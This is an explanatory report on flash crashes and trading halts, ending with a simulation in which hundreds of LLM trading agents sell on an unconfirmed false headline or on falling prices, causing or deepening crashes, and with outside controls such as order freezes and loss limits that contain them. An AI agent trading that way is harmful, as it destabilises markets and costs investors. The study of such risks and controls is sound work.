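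In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen propose a different cause, the failure of arbitrage between markets. Arbitrageurs normally buy where a large seller is pushing the price down and quickly resell in other markets. This connects the seller to buyers everywhere, and when it fails, the seller reaches only local buyers (Menkveld 2017). INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Flash Crash* reports that prices in different venues had diverged just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first were the first to crash. In April 2015, the US Department of Justice brought 22 criminal counts, including fraud and market manipulation, against the trader Navinder Sarao, according to Encyclopedia.pub. The charges alone don't establish how much his trading contributed to the crash.

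These explanations are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. If the main cause was one algorithm that ignored price, brokers could require such algorithms to take price into account. If the links between markets broke, a stop in one market could help only if it gave arbitrageurs a chance to restore them, and a stop that cut another link could do harm.

The regulators concluded that pausing a market can be effective in letting people reassess and algorithms reset their parameters. The steepest part of the fall ended exactly at the pause, which supports their conclusion. But the E-mini had just lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and bargain hunters might have appeared a few seconds later even without the pause. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee advising the regulators thought the pause had worked well but that five seconds might be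 too short after major news.

### 24 August 2015: too many separate stops

After the 2010 flash crash, US regulators introduced trading pauses for individual securities and later replaced them with the Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) mechanism. On 24 August 2015, during a worldwide sell-off over China's economy, LULD pauses in different securities interfered with one another.

The trouble was worst in exchange-traded funds (ETFs), whose shares trade on an exchange like those of a company. Trading firms keep an ETF's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning, almost half the securities that ETFs held did not start trading when the NYSE opened, because of safeguards against a catastrophic sell-off. ETF prices then fell rapidly and set off 1,278 trading halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug.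 24 market slide*.

An ETF might hold equal amounts of two stocks that both closed at $100 the night before. One opens at $94 and the other hasn't opened. The ETF is worth $97 a share if the second stock is unchanged, $94 if it has also fallen 6%, and less if it has fallen further. A trading firm that buys the ETF at $95 can't protect itself by selling the second stock, so it waits or bids much lower. A lower bid can push the ETF's price out of its band and halt the ETF too. Futures could have served as a rough guide to value, but trading in CME's share-index futures had also stopped several times, after falls of 5% overnight and 7%, as Bourgaize Murray notes in *Revisiting Circuit Breakers in the Wake of Black Monday*.

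Reports differ on how many of the halts involved funds. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* attributes all 1,278 to 327 exchange-traded products. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* reports that an SEC commissioner cited an estimate of more than 1,000, or about 85% of that day's halts. The two figures are consistent if 1,278 was the total for funds and ordinary shares combined.

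Halts were not the only problem, since a large ETF that tracks the Nasdaq 100 was also extremely volatile even though its holdings trade on Nasdaq, not the NYSE. Gerig and Murphy, two SEC economists, found in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* that the ETF pauses resulted from a surge in trading and a pullback by the firms that usually supply buy and sell orders. ETFs that moved closely with the S&P 500 were more likely to pause. These findings explain what triggered the pauses better than they explain the pauses' effects. According to The Trade, the SEC's staff blamed trading rules and opening procedures for the volatility, but Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump*, describes the staff's conclusions as purely factual. According to a summary by the law firm Katten, *Research Note Equity Market Volatility*, those conclusions do cover the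 exchanges' lack of a uniform approach.

The private stops of 2010 had caused a similar problem. It is prudent for a firm to switch off its program or for an exchange to delay trading in one stock. But when many do so at different moments, the remaining traders lose both the prices they rely on and their counterparties.

### October 2016: sterling falls without a common halt

Nobody can halt the whole market for immediate ("spot") currency trades, because it is spread over many platforms. The European trading rules known as MiFID II don't cover it either, according to the FCA's *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash*. Sterling futures, a much smaller market, trade on CME, which has automatic pauses.

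Just after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, traders began selling sterling heavily. It dropped from $1.2600 to $1.2494 in about eight seconds, according to Pound Sterling Live's *Flash crash of the Pound*. In all, it lost nearly 10% in about 40 seconds. Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace (2018), in *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode*, estimated from past trading how far such an imbalance of orders should move the exchange rate. Their estimate of 1.03% to 2.87% is consistent with the first 1.8% of the fall, but not with the rest.

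In *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), whose members are central banks, blamed the crash on a combination of factors. It gave significant weight to the time of day and to mechanical selling, including sales by firms that had to hedge options. Like portfolio insurance, such hedging can require more selling as the price falls. The staff on duty at banks in Asia also had less experience with sterling and were allowed to take less risk.

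The futures pauses probably didn't help. In *Remarks of Chairman Timothy Massad before the Conference on the Evolving Structure* (2016), the CFTC's chairman said that two or so pauses and a halt came only after the 15 seconds in which most of the decline in futures occurred. According to the BIS account quoted by Pound Sterling Live, the stop in futures trading then encouraged more dealers to leave the spot market, because they relied on futures prices to set their own. Noss and colleagues consider this plausible but say it is hard to know how much weight to give it.

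Sterling still recovered quickly. Buy orders returned after about half a minute, thinned out again, and began a lasting recovery about 150 seconds after the fall started. Sterling regained most of its loss within ten minutes. This weakens the case that the five-second pause caused the 2010 recovery, since a flash crash can evidently reverse without a common stop. A pause with an auction might have prevented the second shortage of buyers, but there is no way to check.

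### Agents that learn or read the news

The selling programs of 2010 followed fixed instructions, and if the stop worked, it was because other traders came back to buy. Agents that learn might not come back. In the fund game, Q-learning agents abandoned a profitable action after a run of bad results. A market-making program that learned the same way could stop buying after a few costly crashes, even if buying at the reopening was profitable on average. Because crashes are rare, it would have few opportunities to learn otherwise.

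LLM agents may be too slow to respond during a short trading pause. CME still used five-second pauses in January 2025, according to a presentation from the futures industry body FIA (2025), and CME's software checks for price jumps over periods as short as a millisecond. A reasoning model can take longer than five seconds to finish one answer, so it could miss the reopening auction. The auction would then lose a buyer or a seller, depending on which order the model would have placed.

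The right length for a halt is harder to choose when news sets off the selling. INSEAD Knowledge lists a 2013 flash crash that followed a false report of explosions at the White House, which hackers posted from the Associated Press's Twitter account. Five seconds is enough time to gather orders but not to establish that a story is false. An LLM agent could also treat the halt itself as bad news. The closest precedent from 2010 is the staff at trading firms, who saw everything fall at once, suspected a disaster and stayed out of the market. Many agents running on the same model might all draw that conclusion at the same time.

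The 2010 algorithm also could not anticipate the pause, because its instructions did not depend on price. An agent that has read the exchange's rules, or has been through enough halts, could hurry to sell as the price approaches the level at which trading stops.

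## Trading halts and the rush to trade before them

A trading halt has a reference price, a threshold for how far the price may move from it, a pause of fixed length and, usually, an auction that restarts trading at a single price. These settings also affect the incentive to sell before a halt.

### The US rules

For the US stock market as a whole, the reference price is the previous day's closing value of the S&P 500. A fall of 7% stops trading in all shares and share options for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes. Each of these halts can occur only once a day, and neither can begin at or after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

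The exchanges arrived at these levels by trial and error, according to the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). The first thresholds, set in 1988, were fixed point drops in the Dow Jones index, equal at the time to falls of 12% and 19%. The exchanges raised the lower threshold in 1997, but share prices had risen so much that by October it equalled a fall of only 4.5%. It triggered a halt that month that the industry thought unjustified, and in 1998 the exchanges switched to thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%. In the 2010 flash crash, the Dow fell about 9% without triggering a market-wide halt, and the exchanges adopted the present levels in 2012.

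Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) covers single securities. Its reference price is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. The band extends 5% either side of that average for large companies' shares and the more heavily traded ETFs, and 10% for most other securities. Securities priced at $3 or less have wider bands, and the 5% band doubles in the last 25 minutes of the day.

Suppose a large company's shares have averaged $25.00 over the last five minutes. No trade may take place outside a band of $23.75 to $26.25. A fund then sells heavily, and buyers withdraw until the cheapest shares on offer cost $23.75. This starts a "limit state" of up to 15 seconds. If buyers take every share on offer at that price, or the sellers cancel their orders, trading continues. If even 100 shares are left when the 15 seconds end, the exchange that lists the company pauses trading for five minutes.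 It can extend the pause by another five, according to the LULD Plan's website.

Most limit states do not lead to trading pauses. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 limit states that year, including those caused by rising prices, and 10,763 pauses. There were about 43 pauses on an average trading day, most of them in the shares of smaller companies.

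LULD's moving reference price makes it good at catching sudden drops but poor at catching steady ones. A share that loses 1% a minute trades about 2.5% below its five-minute average. Its gap from the official reference price can grow to about 3.5%, because that price changes only in steps of at least 1%. The share therefore never touches a 5% band, even though it loses 26% in half an hour. A market-wide halt is triggered by a fall from a fixed level, so it would catch a decline like this across the whole index. But the fixed level also lets everyone see all day how far away the halt is.

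### Europe, and trading through the night

MiFID II requires European trading venues to be able to halt or constrain trading after a sharp price move, but each venue sets its own thresholds. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020) explains that the move can be measured against a static reference price, such as the previous close, or a dynamic one, such as the last trade. A breach often switches the share into an auction, which traders call a volatility interruption. Unlike a US pause, which covers every exchange, the interruption applies only on the venue that calls it, so the same share may keep trading elsewhere.

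LULD had no substantive amendments in 2025 but was greatly extended in 2026. Several US exchanges are opening for 23 hours a day, five days a week, from 9 p.m. on Sunday 6 December, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) contains the rules for the new session. Between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., most shares may fall up to 20% below the official close or the last sale as of 7:45 p.m., whichever is lower. If a share closed at $25 and last traded at $24 that evening, it can fall to $19.20 overnight.

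If the price reaches the band, trading does not pause automatically. The listing exchange may halt the share, which then stays closed for the rest of the overnight session. The band prevents a sale at $19.19, but without a pause there is no auction to bring buyers together. The market-wide thresholds don't apply overnight because they take effect only from 9:30 a.m. The exchanges describe the bands as interim and plan to revise them using data from the first months. Overnight trading was only 0.8% of US volume in the second quarter of 2026, up from 0.1% in 2021.

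### Arguments for and against a halt

Halts can do more than let frightened people calm down. Greenwald and Stein argued in 1991 that, when traders lack information, a halt can make more of it available and so help shares reach the investors who value them most. Guillaumie and colleagues describe how a halt might bring in buyers. Someone who thinks a $25 share is worth $24 may not bid for it at $23.75 during a fast fall, because the order could execute at almost any price. In an auction, that buyer can set a maximum and pay the same price as everyone else.

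A halt can also interrupt a run. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) models shareholders who can behave like bank depositors, selling because they expect others to sell. It also identifies conditions in which a halt does more harm than good.

Subrahmanyam (1994) objected to trading halts because some investors have to trade, whatever the price. If they expect a halt, they trade earlier, when fewer people are ready to take the other side, so their orders move the price more. In the model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), a coming halt destabilizes prices even if nobody is forced to trade, short of information or afraid.

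### How a coming halt lowers the price

The model has two investors who disagree about a company's prospects. The optimist borrows from the pessimist to buy more shares than they could afford alone. This borrowing is safe as long as the optimist can sell some shares whenever the price drops.

Nobody can sell during a halt, so a large enough fall in value would wipe out an investor with debts. The optimist therefore sells shares to pay off all debt by the time trading stops. Only the pessimist can buy them, so the price at the moment of the halt has to fall to what the pessimist thinks the shares are worth, even if the pessimist owns only a small part of the wealth in the market.

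Both investors can anticipate this. Shares that will soon fetch only the pessimist's price are already worth less, so the optimist starts selling before the price reaches the threshold. From then on, each piece of bad news lowers the price both by reducing the value of the company and by bringing the halt closer. This produces the magnet effect, in which the price becomes more volatile and reaches the threshold sooner than it would have without the rule.

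An earlier draft of the paper by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) gives a numerical example. The halt comes after a 5% fall and lasts until the end of the day. The company's underlying value has a volatility of 3% a day, the optimist starts with 90% of the wealth, and the pessimist expects daily growth to be two percentage points lower than the optimist expects. With three-quarters of the day left, the pessimist values the shares 1.5% lower than the optimist does. Without the halt rule, the price stays close to the optimist's valuation because the optimist holds most of the wealth. With the rule, the price near the threshold is up to 1.2% lower, so bad news worth roughly 4% is enough to cause a 5% fall. Price volatility reaches 6% a day at the threshold, compared with a peak of about 3.2% without the rule.

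The effect weakens late in the day, when the closure would be shorter. With a quarter of the day left, the price is at most 0.3% lower and volatility peaks at 4.5%. Volatility rises more when pessimists have little wealth, because the price then has further to fall to reach their valuation.

These numbers overstate what the US thresholds of 7% and 13% would do, because those halts last only 15 minutes. As a rough guide, the typical size of a price move grows with the square root of time. If volatility is 3% over a trading day of 390 minutes, the typical move during a 15-minute halt is

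$$3\%\times\sqrt{15/390}\approx 0.6\%.$$

Over a four-hour closure it is about 2.4%, four times as much. An investor with debts therefore has much more reason to fear a closure for the rest of the day than a short pause.

Chen and colleagues find that halts can also have benefits. In the draft, a halt makes very large daily price swings less likely and protects investors with mistaken beliefs by keeping them from betting on them. In the published version, a halt can help or hurt investors as a whole, depending on how much of their trading shares risk and how much is irrational speculation.

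### China, January 2016

China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016, after a turbulent fall in share prices the year before. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 index of large Chinese companies would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall would close the market for the day.

The index reached both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule. After the 15-minute halt, it fell from the first threshold to the second in seven minutes. On 7 January it reached both again, and the session lasted 30 minutes, including the halt. The regulator suspended the rule the same day.

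Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, studied both days and found a magnet effect near the thresholds. The halts failed to stabilize the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to news. The design made a rush likely because, once trading resumed, the market was only two percentage points from a halt that would lock investors in until the next day. Something similar had happened in the US on 27 October 1997, when trading resumed at 3:06 p.m. after a 30-minute halt and the Dow reached the next threshold by 3:30, closing the market for the day. The MWCB Working Group reports a widespread view that the closeness of the two thresholds may have added to the selling.

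Still, selling was already heavy on these days, and nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without a halt. Chen, interviewed in Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, blames the threshold for being too tight, since Chinese share prices are normally more volatile than American ones and a 5% fall there is less exceptional.

Research on price limits, which forbid trades beyond a certain price but may allow trading to continue within it, is also divided. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports that limits on individual Chinese shares calmed trading. According to *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015), earlier studies found a magnet effect in Korean shares, but in US Treasury bond futures, prices tended to turn back before the limit. The 2018 paper also cites a study of the Tehran stock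 exchange in which institutional investors contributed more to the magnet effect than other investors. If that holds elsewhere, professional skill doesn't remove the effect and may strengthen it.

### The United States, March 2020

The present US thresholds first triggered trading halts at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the S&P 500 fell 7% on four days in less than two weeks.

| Date in 2020 | Halt began | Lowest point, compared with previous close | Close, compared with previous close |
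|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group, made up of exchanges and their regulatory body with advisers from large trading and investment firms, concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. All S&P 500 shares reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Price quotes became steadier, and after most of the halts, more LULD pauses were for rising prices than for falling ones. But CME stopped its index futures by hand after hearing of each halt on a conference call, about a minute late, and about 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime. Since October 2020, the futures have reopened five minutes before shares to give share traders a reference price.

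The group also found no evidence of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. The index kept falling after each halt but never reached 13%, and on 11 March it fell by at most 6.1%, so it didn't seem to be drawn to either threshold. The group therefore rejected a 2016 proposal from an SEC advisory subcommittee, prompted partly by events in China, to raise the first threshold to 10%.

This is weak evidence against a magnet effect, which concerns how prices behave as they approach a threshold. On the three mornings in the table, S&P 500 futures had already hit their own 5% limit overnight, and the market opened so low that shareholders had at most a few minutes to sell before the halt, and only one second on 16 March. Prices approached the threshold gradually only on 18 March, over about two hours, so the four halts provide little more than one observation of how traders behave as a halt nears.

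Studies with finer data disagree. The WFE, the exchanges' international trade association, examined trade and quote records from the four days and found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. Chen and colleagues examined every trade in E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020 and found that as the market approached the nearest threshold, volatility and trading volume rose and sharp falls became more likely. The most telling result is that volatility rose faster and faster close to the threshold, since large falls are volatile with or without a halt ahead. Chen told Vereckey that the market in March 2020 showed no obvious signs of dysfunction and would probably have managed without the halts.

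In *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, Dong, Chen and colleagues examined nine market-wide halts in six countries that month. Prices accelerated toward the limit, but trading volume fell in most cases. Buyers may have withdrawn before the halts, which would have let a few sales move the price a long way. That would also explain why the WFE saw no burst of aggressive selling even as prices accelerated, but not why volume rose in the futures.

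### Pauses in single shares

Trading halts in single shares are common enough to study in large samples. Guillaumie and colleagues studied halts in 10,000 financial instruments on European venues between April and December 2016. After a halt, volatility was significantly lower, and prices absorbed new information no worse than before. But the gap between the best buying and selling prices widened, which made trading more expensive. Part of the drop in volatility might have happened without a halt, because halts occur at extreme moments, which tend to pass.

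They also found that when a share's main venue halted, trading in that share nearly stopped on other venues that still allowed it, because investors were waiting for the auction price. A pause can therefore spread to other venues without a rule to coordinate it, although a program that reads only its own venue's prices might keep trading.

*Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange* (Brugler and Linton, 2014) found that suspensions did not necessarily improve later trading in the suspended share, but in falling markets they helped keep poor trading conditions from spreading to other shares.

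### Which benefits survive when programs trade

No market where AI agents do much of the selling has yet gone through a trading halt, so what follows is inference from the rules and from how such agents behave in experiments.

A trading halt doesn't calm AI agents as it might calm human traders. A pause doesn't change a program's rule or a Q-learning agent's scores, and an LLM agent has no fright to get over. The agents' owners may still benefit, however. *Critical Market Crashes* mentions the argument that a halt gives brokers time to reach clients for new instructions or for more margin, the money that backs borrowed positions. Even if an agent can answer at once, its owner may need time to find the money.

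A halt probably still allows time to find buyers when the traders are AI agents, because that doesn't depend on the seller's state of mind. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulated a market of programmed traders, including some that sell automatically to limit a loss. Halts and price limits both reduced a fall that started with mistaken orders, even though a pause could not calm these traders. The simulation covers individual shares, and the paper warns that a halt tied to an index can make traders hurry to sell.

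Real auctions also need buyers. In March 2020, the five most active firms accounted for a larger share of reopening auctions than of ordinary opening auctions in almost every group of securities. If those firms came to rely on similar models that all led them to stay out, a longer pause wouldn't help much. A slow LLM agent could miss a 15-second limit state, but it has plenty of time to join the auction after a five-minute pause.

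The rush to trade before a halt could become stronger with AI agents, because the model of Chen and colleagues requires foresight and an aversion to being trapped, and neither is unique to people. LULD gives a Q-learning agent thousands of pauses a year to learn from. Market-wide halts occurred on only five days between 1988 and 2020, too few to learn from outside a simulator. But an LLM agent could read the thresholds, and perhaps the research on the magnet effect, and sell early the first time the market neared a threshold.

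Whether an AI agent would rush to sell before a trading halt depends on its instructions. The price could move either way during a halt, so an agent told only to maximize its expected return has no reason to sell early unless it expects the price to be lower when trading resumes. It might expect that if it thinks other agents are about to sell. An agent with borrowed money or a strict limit on losses has a reason to sell early regardless of what it expects other agents to do.

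Fast programs could also change the timing of a rush. A person who worries about a halt at a 7% fall might start selling when the market is down 5%, while a program that trades in milliseconds can wait until the market is down 6.9%. If many programs wait, their orders will arrive together when few buyers are left. Each program will then do better by selling slightly before the rest, which could make the selling start earlier and earlier.

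Shorter closures and wider gaps between thresholds would give both people and programs less reason to rush. Overnight closures, however, can be long. If an exchange halts a share at 10 p.m., holders can't sell it for at least six hours. One ground for such a halt is that traders keep placing orders outside the 20% band. An agent watching the price approach the edge of the band could see that risk and sell while its owner is asleep.

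## Trading pauses tested on language-model traders

A simulation by Wang and Saxena is the closest thing to a trial of a US trading pause on LLM agents. They measured how three language models trade a single position, then let hundreds of agents with the same habits trade one stock in an artificial market. The agents caused some crashes and deepened others, and a simulated version of Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) did little about either problem. Automatic limits between the agents and the market worked much better.

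### How the models respond to bad news and falling prices

The models were gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash. Each took 324 tests. In each test, the model received a stock's recent prices and details of its own 300-share position, and had to answer with a single order to buy, sell or hold. Across the tests, the latest five-minute price change ranged from −6% to +6%, and the position was either new or already 3% below its purchase price. Half the tests included an alarming, unsourced headline about the company.

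The headline made DeepSeek and Gemini sell every time and Luna 77% of the time. When they sold, they sold all or nearly all of their shares. Without a headline, the models differed. Luna never traded. After a 6% fall, DeepSeek sold in 89% of tests if its position was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if its position was new, but sold in up to a third of tests if the position was losing money.

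Other kinds of bad company news had much the same effect as the original headline. So did a prompt in which analysts summarized the situation and a risk manager urged caution. DeepSeek still sold in at least 25 of 27 tests and Luna in at least 20.

Wang and Saxena also tested the models on four hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three models sold everything in response to the fake press release about Emulex in 2000. On two of the other hoaxes, Luna almost always held, and nearly all its replies included a request for confirmation. Gemini sold in only 28% of decisions on the false White House report of 2013, and most of its other replies identified the hoax. After the researchers changed one name in the report, Gemini sold in 96% of decisions. It had apparently relied on memory of the hoax instead of judging whether the claim was plausible, and that memory would not help with a new hoax.

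### A market with one share

The simulated market trades one share, worth $100, for one hour. Each second the price changes by

$$\Delta p_t=\lambda_t F_t+\varepsilon_t,$$

where $F_t$ is the number of shares bought minus the number sold and $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise of about a cent. The price impact $\lambda_t$ is the price change per share. It starts at $0.0004, so one agent's sale of 300 shares lowers the price by 12 cents. It can rise fivefold when prices are volatile, which imitates the disappearance of buyers in 2010, and the same sale then costs 60 cents.

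Value traders pull the price back toward $100. They buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below that. If someone sells 200 shares a second, the price settles at about $97.50, where the value traders buy all 200.

Each agent holds 300 shares and makes a decision every four minutes, buying or selling with the probabilities measured in the tests. The agents' turns are spread over the four minutes, which is roughly how long TradingAgents, a popular open-source design in which several LLM agents debate each trade, took to decide in its fastest configuration.

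Ten minutes into the hour, one of three shocks arrives:

- A false headline reaches 14 out of 15 agents. It lowers the price by 0.1% if there are no agents in the market.
- An outside seller sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, which alone lowers the price by 2.6%.
- An outside seller sells 220,000 shares over five minutes, which alone lowers it by 9.2%, about as much as in the 2010 flash crash.

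Wang and Saxena ran each main setting 50 times and reused the same random noise across settings, so chance explains little of the difference between settings, such as markets with and without a control. They counted a fall in price to at least 5% below the share's value as a flash crash.

### How a few hundred agents cause a crash

The false headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200 and all runs with 300 or more. The rates for the other two models were within eight percentage points of these.

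Two hundred agents hold only 60,000 shares, half as many as the smaller outside seller, whose sale the market absorbs easily. But the agents sell within four minutes instead of ten, and each sells everything in one order. A smooth flow of these orders would lower the price by about $2.90, but several sometimes arrive close together, and the volatility they cause increases the price impact of the next ones. When Wang and Saxena kept the price impact constant, or had each agent split its sale into four orders, 200 agents never caused a crash. With 400 agents, even a smooth flow would lower the price by about $5.80, and every run crashed even when one of these changes was made.

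DeepSeek agents also worsened selling that someone else had begun, because they started to sell once they were losing money. With 300 of them in the market, the smaller outside sale became a flash crash in 94% of runs. In the larger sale, 400 of them deepened the fall from 9.2% to 17.3%, and 800 deepened it to 23.7%. Luna's agents ignored prices, so they made neither sale worse. Such a model can start a crash after a false headline but can't deepen one that is already under way.

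### Why the trading pause did not start

LULD did not pause trading in any of 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price still fell 8.2%.

The five-minute average that sets the LULD band fell along with the price. Suppose a share loses $2 a minute for four minutes, from $100 to $92. The last five minutes include one minute at $100, so the average is $96.80 and the lower edge of the band, 5% below that average, is $91.96. The share has lost 8% without touching the edge, whereas a sudden fall from $100 would have touched it at $95.

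The band probably blocked some trades, because the price fell 9.6% without it. But the price never stayed at the edge of the band for the 15 seconds needed to trigger a pause.

Two simplifications affect this result in opposite directions. The simulated band, as Wang and Saxena describe it, follows the average exactly, while the real reference price moves only in steps of at least 1%. With that delay, the share in the example would reach the edge of its band at about $94, and a pause might follow. But the simulated share is thinly traded, and most real shares of that kind have a 10% band, which would make a pause less likely.

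LULD did better in the larger outside sale, where prices fell faster. It paused trading about twice per run and limited the fall with 400 DeepSeek agents to 12.9%, compared with 17.3% without it. That was still deeper than the 9.2% fall in a market without agents. The agents' orders queued during each pause, and the simulated pause seems to have had no reopening auction, the feature that probably helped most in 2010.

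### Three controls outside the model

Wang and Saxena then tested controls that work on each agent's orders and do not wait for a language model to respond.

An order freeze blocks an agent's new orders for ten minutes if the price falls unusually far within a minute. The threshold is three standard deviations of the price's one-minute changes in a calm market. That is at most about 23 cents in this market, so a few sales close together are enough to trigger the freeze.

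A loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of the value of a full position. The calculation uses the broker's prices, so a false report in the agent's news feed can't affect it. The same control prevents an agent from holding more than 300 shares.

A news check lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it.

The table gives the average deepest fall, in percent, with 400 DeepSeek agents.

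| | False headline | Smaller outside sale | Larger outside sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Agents without controls | 9.6 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| LULD | 8.2 | 6.7 | 12.9 |
| Order freeze | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Loss limit | 3.6 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| News check | 0.1 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Freeze and loss limit | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| All three controls | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |

The loss limit is less effective in runs with the headline, 6% of which still crashed, because the agents sell before they have lost anything. The news check has no effect in runs with the outside sales, because the agents there are reacting to prices.

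A news check that sometimes fails is also poor protection. When it failed for half of the 400 agents, the headline still caused a crash in 88% of runs. Such failures are likely, because the four real hoaxes came through channels such as a hacked news account and a press-release service, and a check of the source's name alone would probably have passed all of them. When the freeze and the loss limit were added, no run crashed, even with the news check failing for half the agents.

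### Stopping an agent or selling its shares

When Wang and Saxena replaced the loss limit with a stop-loss at the same 3% threshold, 400 of 450 shocks ended with the price down by more than half. A stop-loss sells investors' shares automatically at a set price, and many investors would prefer it to a limit that leaves them holding a falling share.

Both controls act at the same level of loss, but the stop-loss adds a seller while the loss limit removes one. The first stop-loss sales lower the price enough to trigger others, which trigger more. Four hundred agents hold 120,000 shares, and even at the lowest price impact, selling them all within a few seconds would lower the price by about $48 before the value traders could buy much. The 50 shocks without a collapse were probably the runs in which Luna's agents faced the smaller outside sale, because the price fell only 2.6% in those runs and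 never reached the stop-loss trigger.

The order freeze did not help, because stop-loss orders bypassed it. With the freeze on, the larger outside sale still led to collapse in all 150 runs. A rule that protects one investor can be ruinous when hundreds follow it, as with portfolio insurance in 1987.

### The cost of stopping

Agents' ordinary trades can trigger the order freeze. In an hour without a shock, the freeze stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average. It stopped Gemini agents, which trade more in calm markets, 2.4 times, which could halt trading for 24 minutes of each hour. Raising the threshold from three to five standard deviations reduced these false halts to 0.2 an hour for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini. With the higher threshold, the freeze and the loss limit together still kept every fall within 1.5 percentage points of the fall without agents.

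Real share prices also make many more sudden moves than prices in a simulated calm market, which vary by random noise of a constant size. The same threshold would therefore probably cause more false halts in practice.

A freeze could also trap investors in a share whose price should fall. To test this, Wang and Saxena lowered the share's true value by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and on average their owners did 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse than if they had held their shares. With the freeze and the loss limit, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

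This test favors stopping, because the value falls once and stays there. If a company collapsed slowly, an agent that stopped trading at a 3% loss would keep its owner invested through the rest of the decline unless the owner intervened.

### Faster agents, mixed models and different clocks

The simulated market was less stable when its agents made decisions more often. When 400 DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four minutes, the price fall after the larger outside sale deepened to 35.9%, because the agents sold into it sooner. The freeze and the loss limit reduced the fall to 9.2%.

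Dividing the agents among the three models did not prevent headline crashes, which still occurred in 92% of runs with 200 agents, because all three models sell on the headline. In the larger outside sale, the mixture limited the price fall to 12.8%, compared with 17.3% for DeepSeek alone, because the third of the agents that followed Luna ignored the falling price.

Giving agents different instructions raised the number of DeepSeek agents needed for a crash. Wang and Saxena added a sentence to each prompt that made the investor one of five types, such as a long-term saver or a day trader. 200 DeepSeek agents then caused a headline crash in only 4% of runs, but 400 still caused one in every run. The change had the opposite effect on Luna, which had ignored prices under the original prompt but sold when they fell if it was made a momentum trader. With mixed instructions, 400 Luna agents turned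 the smaller outside sale into a crash in every run.

Giving each agent its own decision cycle of between one and ten minutes helped most. The headline then caused a crash in only 13% of runs with 400 agents, but in 97% of runs with 600 agents.

### What brokers must already do

Controls like these have a precedent in rules for conventional trading software. Wang and Saxena cite Knight Capital, a US trading firm whose faulty software sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes in 2012 while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million. Its controls had failed to block the orders, and it became the first firm penalized under SEC Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule.

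The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) introduced the rule six months after the flash crash. Under *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker that gives customers access to an exchange must reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look like errors because of their price, size or repetition. The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of these checks, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

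The rule would probably not have prevented the simulated headline crash. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, says in its guidance *Market Access* that the rule's aims include protecting the stability of the financial system. But a customer who sells 300 shares that they own and have fully paid for uses no credit, and the order is neither large nor obviously wrong. Four hundred such orders could pass every check. The danger comes from their number and timing, which a broker that examines each account separately would miss.

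European rules come closer to the order freeze. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm. A firm must have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, including its clients' orders, on every trading venue. It must know which algorithm or client sent each order. It must also limit how often an algorithm can repeat a strategy, and once the algorithm reaches the limit, the system must shut it off until a staff member turns it back on.

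The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to have a similar power to cancel a member's orders if, for example, the order book contains erroneous duplicates.

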